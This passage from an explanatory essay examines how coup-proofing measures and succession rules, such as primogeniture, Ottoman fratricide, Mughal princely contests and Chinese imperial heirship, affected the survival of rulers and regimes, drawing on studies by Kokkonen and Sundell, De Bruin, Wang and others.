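Coup-proofing means taking measures that make a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. One measure is to choose officers who would lose from a change of ruler. Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from his own Sunni Arab minority. In Burundi, after a coup in 1965 and the end of the monarchy in 1966, only three of the 17 officers on the ruling council came from the Hutu majority. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, choosing such officers raises the value of the general's present position. If that position were worth 0.5 instead of 0.25, the general in the example would stay loyal even when the outside threat was small. Many rulers go further and appoint relatives, who are likely to fall with them, although a brother or son with his own troops may also want the throne.

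Scholars disagree about whether rulers also prefer incompetent officers. Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue that they do, because a capable officer can tell when the enemy is weak and betrayal is safe. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler would do better to hire the most capable general and give him fewer troops, since competence costs the ruler nothing and troops are expensive.

Other measures make it harder for officers to plan together. Rulers rotate commanders before any of them builds a personal following, scatter units across the country, staff them with men from other regions and route communications through the centre. McMahon and Slantchev note that an army whose commanders struggle to coordinate may also fight badly.

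Researchers have studied counterbalancing, the use of parallel forces to check the army, more closely than most other measures. These forces include presidential guards, militarised police and militias outside the army's command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent, and that the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, explains that her data cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived, because many earlier studies had looked mainly at the survivors.

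De Bruin also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, to see why counterbalancing works. She concludes that parallel forces help mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. A new ruler may disband a militia that served the old one. In the example of the ten commanders, a militia leader who expects this gets −10 if the coup succeeds, whichever side he took. He gets −30 if he joins a coup that fails, so he has no reason to join unless he is certain it will succeed.

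The rise in attempts probably has two causes. Soldiers resent a new force that competes with them for money and status, and some act before the force is ready. But rulers also create such forces when they already fear a coup. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, notes that she could not rule out the second explanation.

The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies only partly fit this pattern. The rulers of Cuba and Sierra Leone created paramilitary police and survived, and Mali's ruler created a militia and fell. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard and also fell.

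A second armed force can also turn a coup into a war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to do so when an armed counterweight exists. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but another in 1965 grew into a civil war. She concludes that counterbalancing may leave a regime less secure overall. If a new force cut the success rate of coups from 50% to 40%, a 25% rise in attempts would cancel the benefit.

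In his doctoral dissertation, Powell, Thyne's co-author on the list of coups, finds that coup-proofing does prevent coups, although authoritarian rulers who do a lot of it while at high risk of a coup are more likely to face an insurgency. Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, agrees with her and says his own research has left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Because rulers in danger are the most likely to take precautions, simple comparisons will tend to make coup-proofing look less effective than it is. The evidence that parallel forces help to defeat coups is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail to deter them.

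### What every coup has needed

Taken together, these accounts suggest that a coup needs five things:

- **Agents whose obedience the ruler depends on.** These are usually soldiers, but they can also be party leaders, as when the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev.
- **The ability to withdraw that obedience.** An established autocrat's allies have largely lost it.
- **Private communication.** Plotters have to sound each other out before the ruler hears of it.
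- **A shared expectation of success.** Without it, even officers who hate the ruler will stay loyal.
- **A prize worth taking.** It must be worth the risk of death and, in McMahon and Slantchev's model, the burden of facing the old ruler's enemies.

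## The view that succession is the weak point

A ruler's allies know that he will eventually die, and unless they know who will succeed him, they have to guess which side to join. A serious illness forces them all to guess at the same time. On this view, regimes and dynasties are most likely to end around a ruler's death, or when someone decides to remove him before it. Insiders usually remove the ruler in these cases too, so the view is partly about why they act when they do.

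### To name an heir or not

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) builds on two earlier accounts of the problem of succession, by the political scientist John Herz in 1952 and the economist Gordon Tullock in 1987.

A ruler who names no heir creates a coordination problem. Most of his allies would rather keep the rewards he gives them than risk a rebellion, but he cannot reward anyone after his death. If his allies cannot agree on a successor beforehand, they expect a fight and prepare for it. Some may try to take power while he is alive, because the others can then unite behind whoever seizes it first. Montesquieu thought an unclear succession also made rivals more ambitious, since a contender who failed to win the throne could expect prison or death.

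A ruler who names an heir faces what Herz called the crown-prince problem. The heir takes over as soon as the ruler dies, so he has a motive to remove the ruler early, and his rank helps him gather the power to do it. Elizabeth I of England hesitated to name a successor because she feared this. According to the political scientist Jørgen Møller on OUPblog, she told the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked the present government and had their eyes on whoever came next.

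Some monarchs could choose their own successors. Under Peter the Great, Russian law let the czar appoint anyone he liked as heir. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that appointment does not solve the coordination problem, because monarchs often put off the decision or changed their minds after making it.

Tullock's answer was to have the succession pass automatically to an heir much younger than the ruler. Suppose that everyone expects to live to 60 and the king is 50. His brother, who is 48, would inherit at 58 and reign for two years. His son, who is 22, would inherit at 32 and reign for 28. A successful coup today would let the brother reign for 12 years or the son for 38, but a failed one would mean death. The brother gains by rebelling if his chance of success is more than 17% (2 ÷ 12), while the son needs 74% (28 ÷ 38). In practice the brother might also die before the king, which makes waiting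 even less attractive to him.

A young heir also helps with the coordination problem, because the king's allies know whom to support and can expect the heir to reward them for decades. This works best under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest child, usually the eldest son, inherits. As Dincecco (2023) puts the argument in *New Perspectives on State Formation*, primogeniture takes the choice of successor away from the monarch without giving it to anyone else.

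One drawback of primogeniture is that it ignores ability. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, accept the economist Mancur Olson's point that a king's son is almost never the best person for the job, but they think an uncertain succession is worse. The heir may also be too young. When King John of England died in 1216, his son Henry III was nine, and a regent had to fight a civil war and a French prince on his behalf. Møller describes child kings as the system's main weakness.

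### A test on 961 monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with two older arrangements:

- **Election.** The elite chose the monarch, usually from the royal family, as in Anglo-Saxon England and the Holy Roman Empire. There was no crown prince to fear, but nobody could be sure who would come next.
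- **Agnatic seniority.** The ruler's next eldest brother inherited before any son, as in early Poland and Kiev. The heir was known in advance, but he was often only slightly younger than the ruler.

Both of these tended to produce adults who could lead an army, which is probably why elites had adopted them.

Kokkonen and Sundell count a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They leave out removals by foreigners, deaths in foreign wars and voluntary abdications. They also leave out deaths where assassination was only rumoured, so their figures probably miss some poisonings. But their count includes kings who died in civil wars while most of the elite supported them.

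People outside the elite almost never deposed a monarch in these centuries. Kokkonen and Sundell found only three possible exceptions, in the Glorious, French and Batavian Revolutions, and did not count them as depositions. Their results therefore concern removals by elites.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
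| Mean reign, years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Mean age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Mean age gap to successor, years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Depositions per 100 ruler-years (approximate) | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The last row is the share deposed divided by the mean reign. The gap is wider here than in the shares, with an elected monarch's yearly risk of being deposed about five times that of a monarch under primogeniture. Across all three groups, domestic opponents removed about 35% of monarchs, or roughly 2.1 per 100 ruler-years.

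The pattern also holds under the narrower definition in John Morby's reference work on dynasties, which leaves out nearly all murders and deaths in civil wars. By that definition, the shares deposed were 8%, 21% and 43%.

Kokkonen and Sundell then used a Cox survival model, which compares rulers who fell at a given point in their reigns with others who had lasted just as long, and estimates how much a condition multiplies the risk at every point. When they controlled only for trends over time, a monarch's risk of deposition was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and 98% higher under agnatic seniority. When they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the risk was still 63% lower under primogeniture than under election, but the difference between agnatic seniority and election was no longer statistically significant.

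They nevertheless conclude that an impatient heir is more dangerous to a ruler than the lack of a clear heir. When they compared each state only with itself, the risk under agnatic seniority was 2.6 times the risk under election. But they had only 124 monarchs to study, and agnatic seniority was less orderly in practice than in theory. Brothers succeeded only 24% of these monarchs, and people who were neither sons nor brothers succeeded 54%. Some of the violence may have come from quarrels over whose turn it was, which is closer to the coordination problem.

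Kokkonen and Sundell also compared monarchs by their actual successors. Those succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by a son. This fits Tullock's idea that sons can wait to inherit, but some of the difference would appear even if sons and brothers were equally patient, because men who overthrow a king often choose his replacement and have good reason not to choose his son. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that they measured the successor after the outcome and do not treat the result as definitive.

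### When a death led to civil war

Ordinary comparisons make it hard to tell whether successions cause civil wars, because the same discontent may lead nobles to depose a king and then to fight each other. In a later study, Kokkonen and Sundell addressed this problem by focusing on monarchs who died naturally. Plotters usually have no control over when such deaths occur, so if civil wars become more common after them, the succession itself is the likely cause.

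According to the abstract reproduced in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, a study of 28 European states over 800 years found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. Primogeniture reduced this risk, and wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

The first finding is more convincing than the second because the timing of kings' natural deaths was roughly random, while the adoption of primogeniture was not. Looking at natural deaths may also miss some of the damage from an uncertain succession, because nobles who expect an old king to die soon can start fighting while he is still alive.

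Individual cases can also mislead. Henry III's regent inherited a civil war in 1216, but King John's quarrel with the barons had started it the year before. John's death may even have helped to end the war, since barons who hated him had less reason to fight his nine-year-old son.

Other successions led to foreign invasions. Edward the Confessor died in January 1066 without a son, and both Harold Godwinson and William of Normandy claimed the English throne. Kokkonen and Sundell blame the invasion that followed on confusion over whom Edward had chosen. A tally that listed only one cause for the end of each regime would count this simply as a foreign conquest. It would count the fall of the Inca Empire the same way, although two brothers were fighting over the throne when Pizarro invaded in 1531.

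### Royal relatives

*Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) finds that having more relatives generally protected monarchs in 27 European monarchies, even though brothers could be dangerous. Female relatives reduced the risk of deposition both by the family and by outsiders. Male relatives mainly reduced the risk from outsiders and also made civil war less likely.

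The difference between men and women makes sense if a brother could bring the king troops but also had his own claim to the throne. A sister could bring an alliance by marriage, and many kingdoms would not have accepted her as ruler. The number of children a king had may be partly a result of his survival rather than a cause of it, because a king who survives longer has more time to father them. This is less of a problem for brothers and sisters, most of whom were born before his reign began.

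The effect also seems to depend on the rule of succession. Where everyone knew that the eldest son would inherit, his uncles and younger brothers had less to gain from fighting him. *The Politics of Succession* (Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell 2022), the book that brings much of this research together, argues that relatives were more likely to support the monarch under primogeniture than under looser rules.

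### How a male line dies out

A dynasty can end without a coup or a revolt if it runs out of heirs. Primogeniture makes the succession predictable only while the ruler has a living son or a close relative whose claim everybody accepts.

A simple model shows how fragile father-to-son descent is. Suppose each man leaves on average one son who outlives him, as in a stable population, and the number of surviving sons varies by chance (following a Poisson distribution). About 37% of men will then have no surviving son. The chance that five rulers in a row each leave at least one is 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

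Most kings were better fed than their subjects, and many remarried when a wife died. If they left two surviving sons on average, the chance of five successful handovers would rise to 48%. But in Kokkonen and Sundell's data, sons succeeded only 56% of monarchs under primogeniture, and at that rate five in a row would happen less than 6% of the time. The 56% reflects more than biology, because some kings had sons who never got the throne.

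Ruling families lasted longer if they let younger branches inherit. If each man has one surviving son on average, a founder has about a 27% chance of still having a male-line descendant after five generations, but only a 10% chance that the throne has passed from father to son every time. The drawback is that a cousin's claim is easier to dispute than a son's.

The Capetian kings of France were unusually lucky. Between 996 and 1314, eleven of them in succession followed their fathers to the throne. If men had an average of one surviving son, the chance of such a run would be less than 1%, and with an average of two it would be about 20%. The direct male line died out in 1328, and a cousin from the house of Valois became king. Edward III of England had a claim through his mother, and the dispute over whether the French crown could pass through a woman helped to start the Hundred Years' War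 in 1337. The French monarchy survived both the end of the direct line and the war.

The medieval Church made royal lines more likely to die out by limiting kings to one wife at a time. This also reduced the number of quarrelling half-brothers, which is one reason Kokkonen and his co-authors think the Church helped primogeniture to spread. Wang (2018), by contrast, finds that the Church's control of royal marriage and inheritance left European monarchs with fewer male heirs and made deposition more likely, while Chinese emperors had a steadier supply of heirs and faced fewer palace coups.

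According to Acharya and Lee's *Path Dependence in European Development* (2019), most medieval European states gave a clear place in the succession only to the monarch's close male relatives. If he had none, distant cousins and people descended through women made competing claims. Acharya and Lee argue that the resulting wars destroyed institutions and did lasting economic harm. *Lack of Medieval Male Heirs has Modern Impact*, a medieval.eu summary of a 2015 draft of their work, gives the example of Portugal's House of Avis. Its last king, an elderly cardinal, died childless in 1580, and Philip II of Spain, whose mother was Portuguese, sent an army and took the crown.

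This approach is strong because luck largely determines whether a king has sons. Economists have used the same idea to study the German lands, where many wars began over a woman's right to inherit. Naked Capitalism's *Wars Taxation and Increases in Representation* (2025) explains that a noble's first child was about equally likely to be a boy or a girl, but a girl could lead to a dispute. The sex of the child, a matter of chance, therefore made some places more prone to war than others.

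Whether a king had a son was not entirely a matter of luck, however. A king who died young, perhaps because somebody killed him, had less time to father one, so political trouble can cause a shortage of sons as well as result from it. The sex of a first child is harder to explain by political trouble.

Inheritance through daughters provided a fallback, but it could also end a kingdom by uniting it peacefully with another. Of the 19 states in Kokkonen and Sundell's data that used primogeniture throughout their existence, ten survived to 1800. Eight others disappeared peacefully through unions with other states, brought about by marriage and inheritance, and only Mallorca was conquered.

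All 11 states that kept to election or agnatic seniority lost their independence, nine of them through conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell take this as tentative evidence that stable successions made states stronger in the long run. But most of the nine lay in eastern or south-eastern Europe, within reach of Ottoman or Mongol armies, and a better rule of succession might not have saved them. Primogeniture was also associated at first with a higher risk that foreigners would depose the ruler, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

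### Did primogeniture stabilise thrones, or did stable thrones adopt it?

The murder of monarchs became much rarer while primogeniture was spreading. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a 2011 study by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who counted 1.1 murders per 100 ruler-years in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. A monarch who reigned for 20 years would have had about a 20% risk of being murdered at the earlier rate and 4% at the later one. Eisner noticed that the two trends coincided, but he did not test whether one caused the other.

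Over the same 700 years, states also grew stronger, bureaucracies expanded and parliaments became more common. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, who study the length of reigns in Europe and the Islamic world, point out that European reigns began to lengthen centuries before primogeniture became widespread in the twelfth century. Causation could also run the other way, because a king needs a firm hold on his nobles to make them give up their right to choose his successor.

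Kokkonen and Sundell best answer this objection by comparing each state only with itself, which rules out lasting differences between, say, France and Poland as an explanation. Twelve states changed their rule of succession during the period, and in this comparison the risk of deposition was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. The political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard had already found that Danish and Swedish monarchs were safer after their countries adopted primogeniture by law.

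Comparing a state before and after it changed its rule of succession does not rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time. In 1660 Frederick III of Denmark made his elective crown hereditary and also abolished the council through which the high nobility had limited his power. Abolishing the council would have made his successors safer even if the crown had stayed elective.

How Kokkonen and Sundell recorded the rules may also exaggerate the effect. They counted a new succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had then lasted a year, so a primogeniture law that failed immediately would not count against primogeniture. They obtained similar results when they used long periods of father-to-son succession in practice instead of the law. That check is weaker than it looks, because such periods can occur only where kings keep their thrones.

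The origins of primogeniture fit less well with the idea that stable monarchies adopted it. It first appeared around the year 1000 in what are now France and northern Spain. In *The Politics of Succession*, Kokkonen and colleagues trace its rise to a time when power was fragmented and royal administrations were rudimentary. The earliest adopters do not seem to have been secure kings with obedient nobles, though later ones such as Frederick III may have been.

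In his 2023 review, *Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*, the medieval historian Jonathan Lyon objects to the book's choice of cases. He thinks it favours places that had become recognisable modern states by 1800 and neglects other kinds of political community, above all the Holy Roman Empire, which it stops counting as a functioning state after 1356. If the book leaves out places that lasted for centuries without primogeniture, it will make primogeniture look more necessary than it was. Lyon also rejects the book's account of the Church as a single actor with a single plan for family life.

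Primogeniture probably made European thrones safer. The drop in risk is large, it appears within states as well as between them, and the age gaps in the data are what Tullock's argument predicts. But the rule may well have reduced the risk by less than two-thirds, since some of the kings who introduced it were also weakening their nobles in other ways.

The figures also concern monarchs rather than dynasties. Kokkonen and Sundell report that dynasties, too, lasted longer under primogeniture, but a fall in depositions does not necessarily mean an equal fall in the number of dynasties that ended.

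Smith's *Storm from the Steppes* (2025), a study of more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia, finds that rulers under father-to-son succession reigned for about 15 years on average, compared with about six under other systems. In nine modern absolute monarchies that Kokkonen and Sundell examined, elites deposed none of the 11 monarchs under primogeniture and 11 of the 33 who ruled under other systems. Imperial China complicates the claim that stability required strict primogeniture. Its emperors often passed the throne to a son who was not the eldest, yet Wang finds that they stayed in power longer than European monarchs.

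## Where rulers died or competed and the regime survived

Most dictatorships survived the deaths of their rulers, which would be surprising if regimes were weakest at succession. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied the 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and found that the same regime usually carried on under a new leader. Some dynasties also lasted for centuries without primogeniture, including two that let princes fight each other for the throne.

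### Dictators who died in office

*What happens when ailing dictators die?* compares dictators' deaths in office with the other ways autocrats left power, such as coups, revolts and term limits. The Good Authority article is two political scientists' summary of their study.

| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |
| Regime still in place the following year | 87% | 43% |
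| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |
| Fallen regimes replaced by another autocracy | 70% | 54% |

The gap between the two columns makes a ruler's death look less dangerous to the regime than it was. A revolt that drives out a ruler often ends the regime at the same moment, so regimes were bound to do badly after "other exits". A fairer comparison is between the first year after a death and the years that followed. About 13% of the regimes had fallen by the following year, but over the next four years the survivors fell at only about 3% a year. On these figures, a ruler's death made collapse roughly four times as likely for a time, though most regimes survived.

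One explanation for why regimes survive a ruler's death in office is that the people who had chosen to support him can expect to keep their positions if they agree on a successor quickly, and could lose everything in a fight. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite passed it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime survived.

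Parties and armies made agreement easier. Highly personal dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military, collapsed after 22% of rulers' deaths, compared with 6% for dictatorships with stronger institutions. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) conclude in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a regime crisis is especially likely when a dictator who has concentrated great power dies. The two findings are compatible, since personal regimes faced a much higher risk of collapse but nearly four in five still survived.

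The count of deaths also leaves out succession crises that broke out while the ruler was alive. In 1987, Ben Ali removed Bourguiba, who was 84, by having doctors declare him unfit to govern. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, describe two later cases. Many observers think that Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass power to his son Gamal caused the unrest among the Egyptian elite that opened the way to the revolution of 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 after he seemed to be preparing the presidency for his wife, Grace. Tallies list these endings as coups or revolts, so the 79 deaths are mostly successions in which nobody had felt the need, or had the strength, to act before the ruler died.

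### Why medieval deaths look more dangerous

Kokkonen and Sundell's results for European monarchs differ from those of the modern study partly because the two make different comparisons. Kokkonen and Sundell tested whether civil war was more likely after a natural death than at other times, while the modern study mainly compared the damage done by a death with that done by a coup or a revolt. Modern deaths also look dangerous when compared with ordinary years.

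The studies also measure different outcomes. A kingdom could remain a kingdom after a civil war over the crown, often under the same family, and the modern study would count that as survival.

Medieval elites probably had less to lose than modern ones if a regime broke up. A medieval duke had his own castles, followers and revenues, and could hold out against a king he disliked. Kokkonen and Sundell quote the historian Marc Bloch's remark that a feudal vassal looking for a war thought first of fighting his own lord. A modern minister or party secretary usually owes his income and authority to his office, so he has less to fight with and more to lose.

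### Written rules and named deputies

Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that dictators who accept rules of succession face fewer coup attempts. They argue that such rules give some elites more to gain from waiting than from plotting, so plotters have more trouble finding allies.

Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that African autocracies were more likely to transfer power peacefully if their constitutions named the vice-president as successor. She argues that a good succession rule has to protect the ruler from coups and then get his successor into office against rivals. A vice-president controls enough resources to deter other factions, unlike a designated successor without a power base. According to an abstract published by the New Economic School, an earlier version of her paper, using data from around the world, found that having a ruling party did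 little to predict a peaceful succession. This seems at odds with the gap between 22% and 6%, but a party may keep a regime in power even while its members fight over who will lead it.

As with primogeniture, the rulers who adopt such rules may already be the safe ones. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, used a machine-learning model to estimate coup risk in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, and found that autocracies at high risk were less likely to have a vice-president. If only secure rulers dare to appoint a deputy, countries with deputies will have fewer coups even if the deputies do nothing to prevent them. Li, Yu and Zhang, in *Designated Succession*, reach a similar conclusion from a formal model in which a ruler appoints a successor only if he can remove that person.

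Frantz and Stein anticipated this objection and used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in the rules that have no separate connection to coups. Such differences are hard to find in politics, so the protective effect of written rules is plausible but not well established.

When a ruler names one heir, everyone else also learns that they have lost. Mexico's ruling party avoided this problem for decades. Sharman describes 11 peaceful transfers of power there between 1934 and 2000, one every six years. Each president chose his successor from his cabinet but kept up the appearance that three or four secretaries were still in the running. He announced his choice as late as possible, and the party united behind the winner before the losers could organise. The elite knew roughly who the candidates were, when the decision would come and who would make it, but they did not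 know the heir in advance.

### Sons who inherited republics

In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007), Brownlee tested Tullock's argument on 258 post-war autocrats who were not monarchs and had ruled for at least three years. He found 22 cases in which a ruler might have handed power to a son.

Who succeeded the ruler depended largely on whether the ruler or the ruling party had come first. In seven cases the ruler had come first, so the elite had never chosen a leader through the party. Five of these rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Where the party was older than the ruler, sons succeeded in only three of 15 cases, and the new leader usually came from the party. This distinction accounts for 17 of the 22 outcomes.

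Brownlee argues that elites feared an open struggle more than they disliked the son. If they had no tested way to choose a leader, the son was the obvious person to unite behind. Other relatives could be more dangerous. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea overthrew his uncle in 1979, and Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat.

A ruler's son was sometimes installed by force, despite the written rules of succession. When President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo died in February 2005, the constitution made the speaker of parliament his successor, but the speaker was abroad and could not get home. The army installed Eyadéma's son Faure instead.

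Brownlee's study covers only 22 cases and, as Kokkonen and Sundell point out, it explains who took over but not whether hereditary succession made regimes last longer.

### Ottoman princes

The Ottoman dynasty ruled from about 1300 to 1922, and for two centuries it had no formal rule of succession. According to Sharman, the sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital. The prince who won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others died. A law code attributed to Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, allowed a new sultan to execute his brothers to preserve public order. In 1595 Mehmed III had 19 brothers strangled.

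Ottoman fratricide reduced the dangers of an uncertain succession. The elite did not know whom to support until one prince won, but afterwards plotters had no brother to put in his place. A sultan still had to fear his sons, as when Selim I forced his father, Bayezid II, off the throne in 1512.

The practice began to change in 1603, when Ahmed I became sultan at 13. He had no children yet, and he let his brother Mustafa live. Ahmed died in 1617 while his own sons were still young, and the court enthroned Mustafa. Over the following decades, it became customary for the eldest living man of the family to inherit the throne. Princes lived confined in the palace instead of governing provinces. Some sultans still killed their brothers, which nearly ended the dynasty. When Murad IV died in 1640, his brother Ibrahim was the only male Ottoman left.

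Succession by seniority made princes safer but put sultans at much greater risk of being deposed. Between 1413 and 1617, a rival drove out only one sultan, Bayezid II, not counting the boy Mehmed II, who returned the throne to his father in 1446. That is about 0.5 depositions per 100 ruler-years, close to the rate for European monarchs under primogeniture. Between 1617 and 1703, soldiers and officials deposed sultans six times, or about 7 times per 100 ruler-years, compared with 6.3 for European monarchs under agnatic seniority.

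The change of custom probably contributed to the depositions, because soldiers who disliked a sultan now had a replacement waiting in the palace. But one family's history is a small sample, and seventeenth-century sultans also faced long wars, shortages of money and unruly troops. The dynasty survived all six depositions because the rebels put another Ottoman on the throne each time.

### Mughal princes

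The Mughal emperors, who ruled much of India from the sixteenth century, also let their sons compete. In *The Princes of the Mughal Empire* (2012), Munis Faruqui argues that the resulting rebellions and wars strengthened the empire, though earlier historians had treated them as a weakness. A prince who expected to fight for the throne had to spend years gathering soldiers, money and allies, which drew local chiefs, bankers and religious leaders into imperial politics. On Faruqui's account, the contests spread Mughal power and renewed it in each generation, and the empire declined when the princes became too weak to build such networks.

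The Mughal regime survived the war of succession that began when Shah Jahan fell ill in 1657. His four sons raised armies, and Aurangzeb defeated the other three and imprisoned his father. The losing princes died, but most of the elite survived, and Aurangzeb took many of his brothers' supporters into his service. Jaswant Singh, a Rajput ruler who had led an army against him in 1658, later governed provinces for him.

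Smith suggests that open contests were common in much of Asia because dynasties relied on mobile cavalry in the Inner Asian style. These armies followed a leader who won and could easily desert one who lost, so a dynasty that relied on them needed a capable adult in charge. He scored dynasties on a three-step scale of reliance on such cavalry, and with each step up, father-to-son succession was 31 to 36 percentage points less likely. Coalitions built on this cavalry grew with every conquest and tended to break up when the conquests stopped.

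A counterargument to Faruqui is that the same contests later weakened the empire. Smith cites Sharma (2015), who links the lack of a clear rule of succession to internal discord in Indian and Middle Eastern empires. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, the Mughals fought several wars of succession in little more than a decade. By then nobles, whom princes had once recruited, were choosing the princes. In 1719 the Sayyids, two powerful brothers, deposed the emperor Farrukhsiyar and had him killed. Four emperors held the throne that year. Governors in Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad began to keep their revenues and rule independently.

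Faruqui's critics can point to these wars, and Faruqui can point to the weakness of the princes who fought them. The wars became more frequent as the princes became weaker, so the evidence does not separate the two explanations well. Smith's argument suggests a possible compromise, in which the benefits of these contests made up for the damage while the empire was expanding and could offer the losers' followers new land and offices, but the contests became mostly harmful once expansion stopped.

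### Chinese emperors and their sons

Wang's *Sons and Lovers* (2018) found that Chinese emperors outlasted European monarchs, using data on more than 1,000 rulers between 1000 and 1800. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, Wang's own account of this research, claims only that they lasted as long. It also reports that the share of Chinese emperors who were deposed fell below 30% after the seventeenth century, while the European share stayed around 30% until the nineteenth.

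Wang attributes much of China's stability to marriage customs. The Church limited European kings to one wife at a time and made divorce very difficult, and a king's illegitimate sons normally could not inherit. Charles II of England had several illegitimate sons but no legitimate child, so his brother James succeeded him in 1685. A Chinese emperor had one empress and as many concubines as he could afford, and the concubines' sons could inherit. Between 221 BC and 1911, emperors averaged 7.6 spouses and 7.0 sons.

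Having many sons also gave emperors a choice of heir. Only about 45% of those who passed on the throne by inheritance left it to their first-born son. Wang thinks the younger sons were probably more capable, but the figures do not measure ability.

The average of seven sons is also misleading. If the number had varied by chance around seven, fewer than one emperor in 1,000 would have had no son, but Wang says only that over 80% had at least one. Some emperors clearly had many sons, while others, such as those who died young, had none. The records also list fewer than half as many daughters as sons, which suggests that chroniclers left out many children.

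Having many sons was not enough to protect a ruler. Muslim rulers could have several wives and many concubines, yet almost 60% of them lost their thrones by force in the eighteenth century. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to their reliance on armies of slave soldiers, which gave rulers little reason to bargain with local notables. Many sons may also have meant many rivals where nobody agreed on how to choose among them.

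The Qing, China's last dynasty, eventually began choosing heirs in secret. The Kangxi emperor had publicly named an heir, deposed him, restored him and deposed him again, while his other sons built factions. His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, wrote down the name of his chosen heir in 1723 and kept it in a sealed box in the palace, which officials opened when he died in 1735. Because nobody else knew the name, no prince could gather supporters as the heir, but the court still had one named successor as soon as the emperor died.

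According to the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, Wang later found that the longest-ruling emperors presided over weaker states. He describes Chinese rulers as facing a trade-off between long reigns and strong states, so an emperor's security is an imperfect guide to the strength of his dynasty.

### When only the losing faction falls

A succession struggle can destroy a leader's circle without ending the regime. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept control as chairman of the Security Council. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe, Tokayev used the mass protests of January 2022 to force Nazarbayev out and arrest his allies, including the intelligence chief. The rest of the elite rushed to declare their loyalty to Tokayev, and the regime survived.

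Contests seem to stay within these limits when the elite agree on who may compete. Mughal princes fought to be emperor and Mexican ministers schemed to be president, but they did not fight over whether there should be an emperor or a ruling party. The agreed group of candidates can be too small, as it was for the Ottomans in 1640, and the arrangement fails completely if there are no candidates or if foreign kings have a claim to be among them.

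Most of the elite must also have more to lose than to gain from a breakdown. Ottoman soldiers and officials could gain from a change of sultan but had little to gain from the end of the dynasty, because the sultan's government paid them and no other family had a comparable claim to the throne. Mughal governors after 1707, by contrast, could keep their provinces and revenues whoever won in Delhi. The Mughal dynasty kept its throne until the British removed the last emperor in 1858, but it had lost most of its empire long before.

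Finally, someone has to declare a winner whom the losers will accept. In 1648 the Ottoman chief mufti, the highest religious authority, issued a legal opinion approving the removal of Sultan Ibrahim, and the rebels enthroned Ibrahim's six-year-old son. In 1957 most of the Soviet party's ruling Presidium wanted to dismiss Khrushchev. He insisted that the larger Central Committee should decide, and it backed him. His rivals lost their posts, but the party kept power. The deciding body need not be the one the constitution names, as the Uzbek and Togolese successions show, but the armed forces have to respect its decision.

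These conditions come partly from looking back at successions that went well, and once an elite has chosen not to fight, it is easy to say that it had too much to lose. A proper test would measure the conditions before the ruler died. Dictatorships with a strong party or army collapse less often, and this is the closest evidence to such a test because those institutions were already in place.

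## The view that revolt from below brings dynasties down

According to the view that revolt from below brings dynasties down, palace plots mostly decide which member of a family rules, and the family loses the throne only when large numbers of its subjects stop obeying. The best evidence comes from China, which had a long series of dynasties and historians who recorded how they ended. Liu Bang, a minor official from a peasant family, led one of the rebel armies that destroyed the Qin dynasty, and then founded the Han. Zhu Yuanzhang, an orphan who had begged for food as a monk, drove the Mongol rulers out of Beijing in 1368 and founded the Ming.

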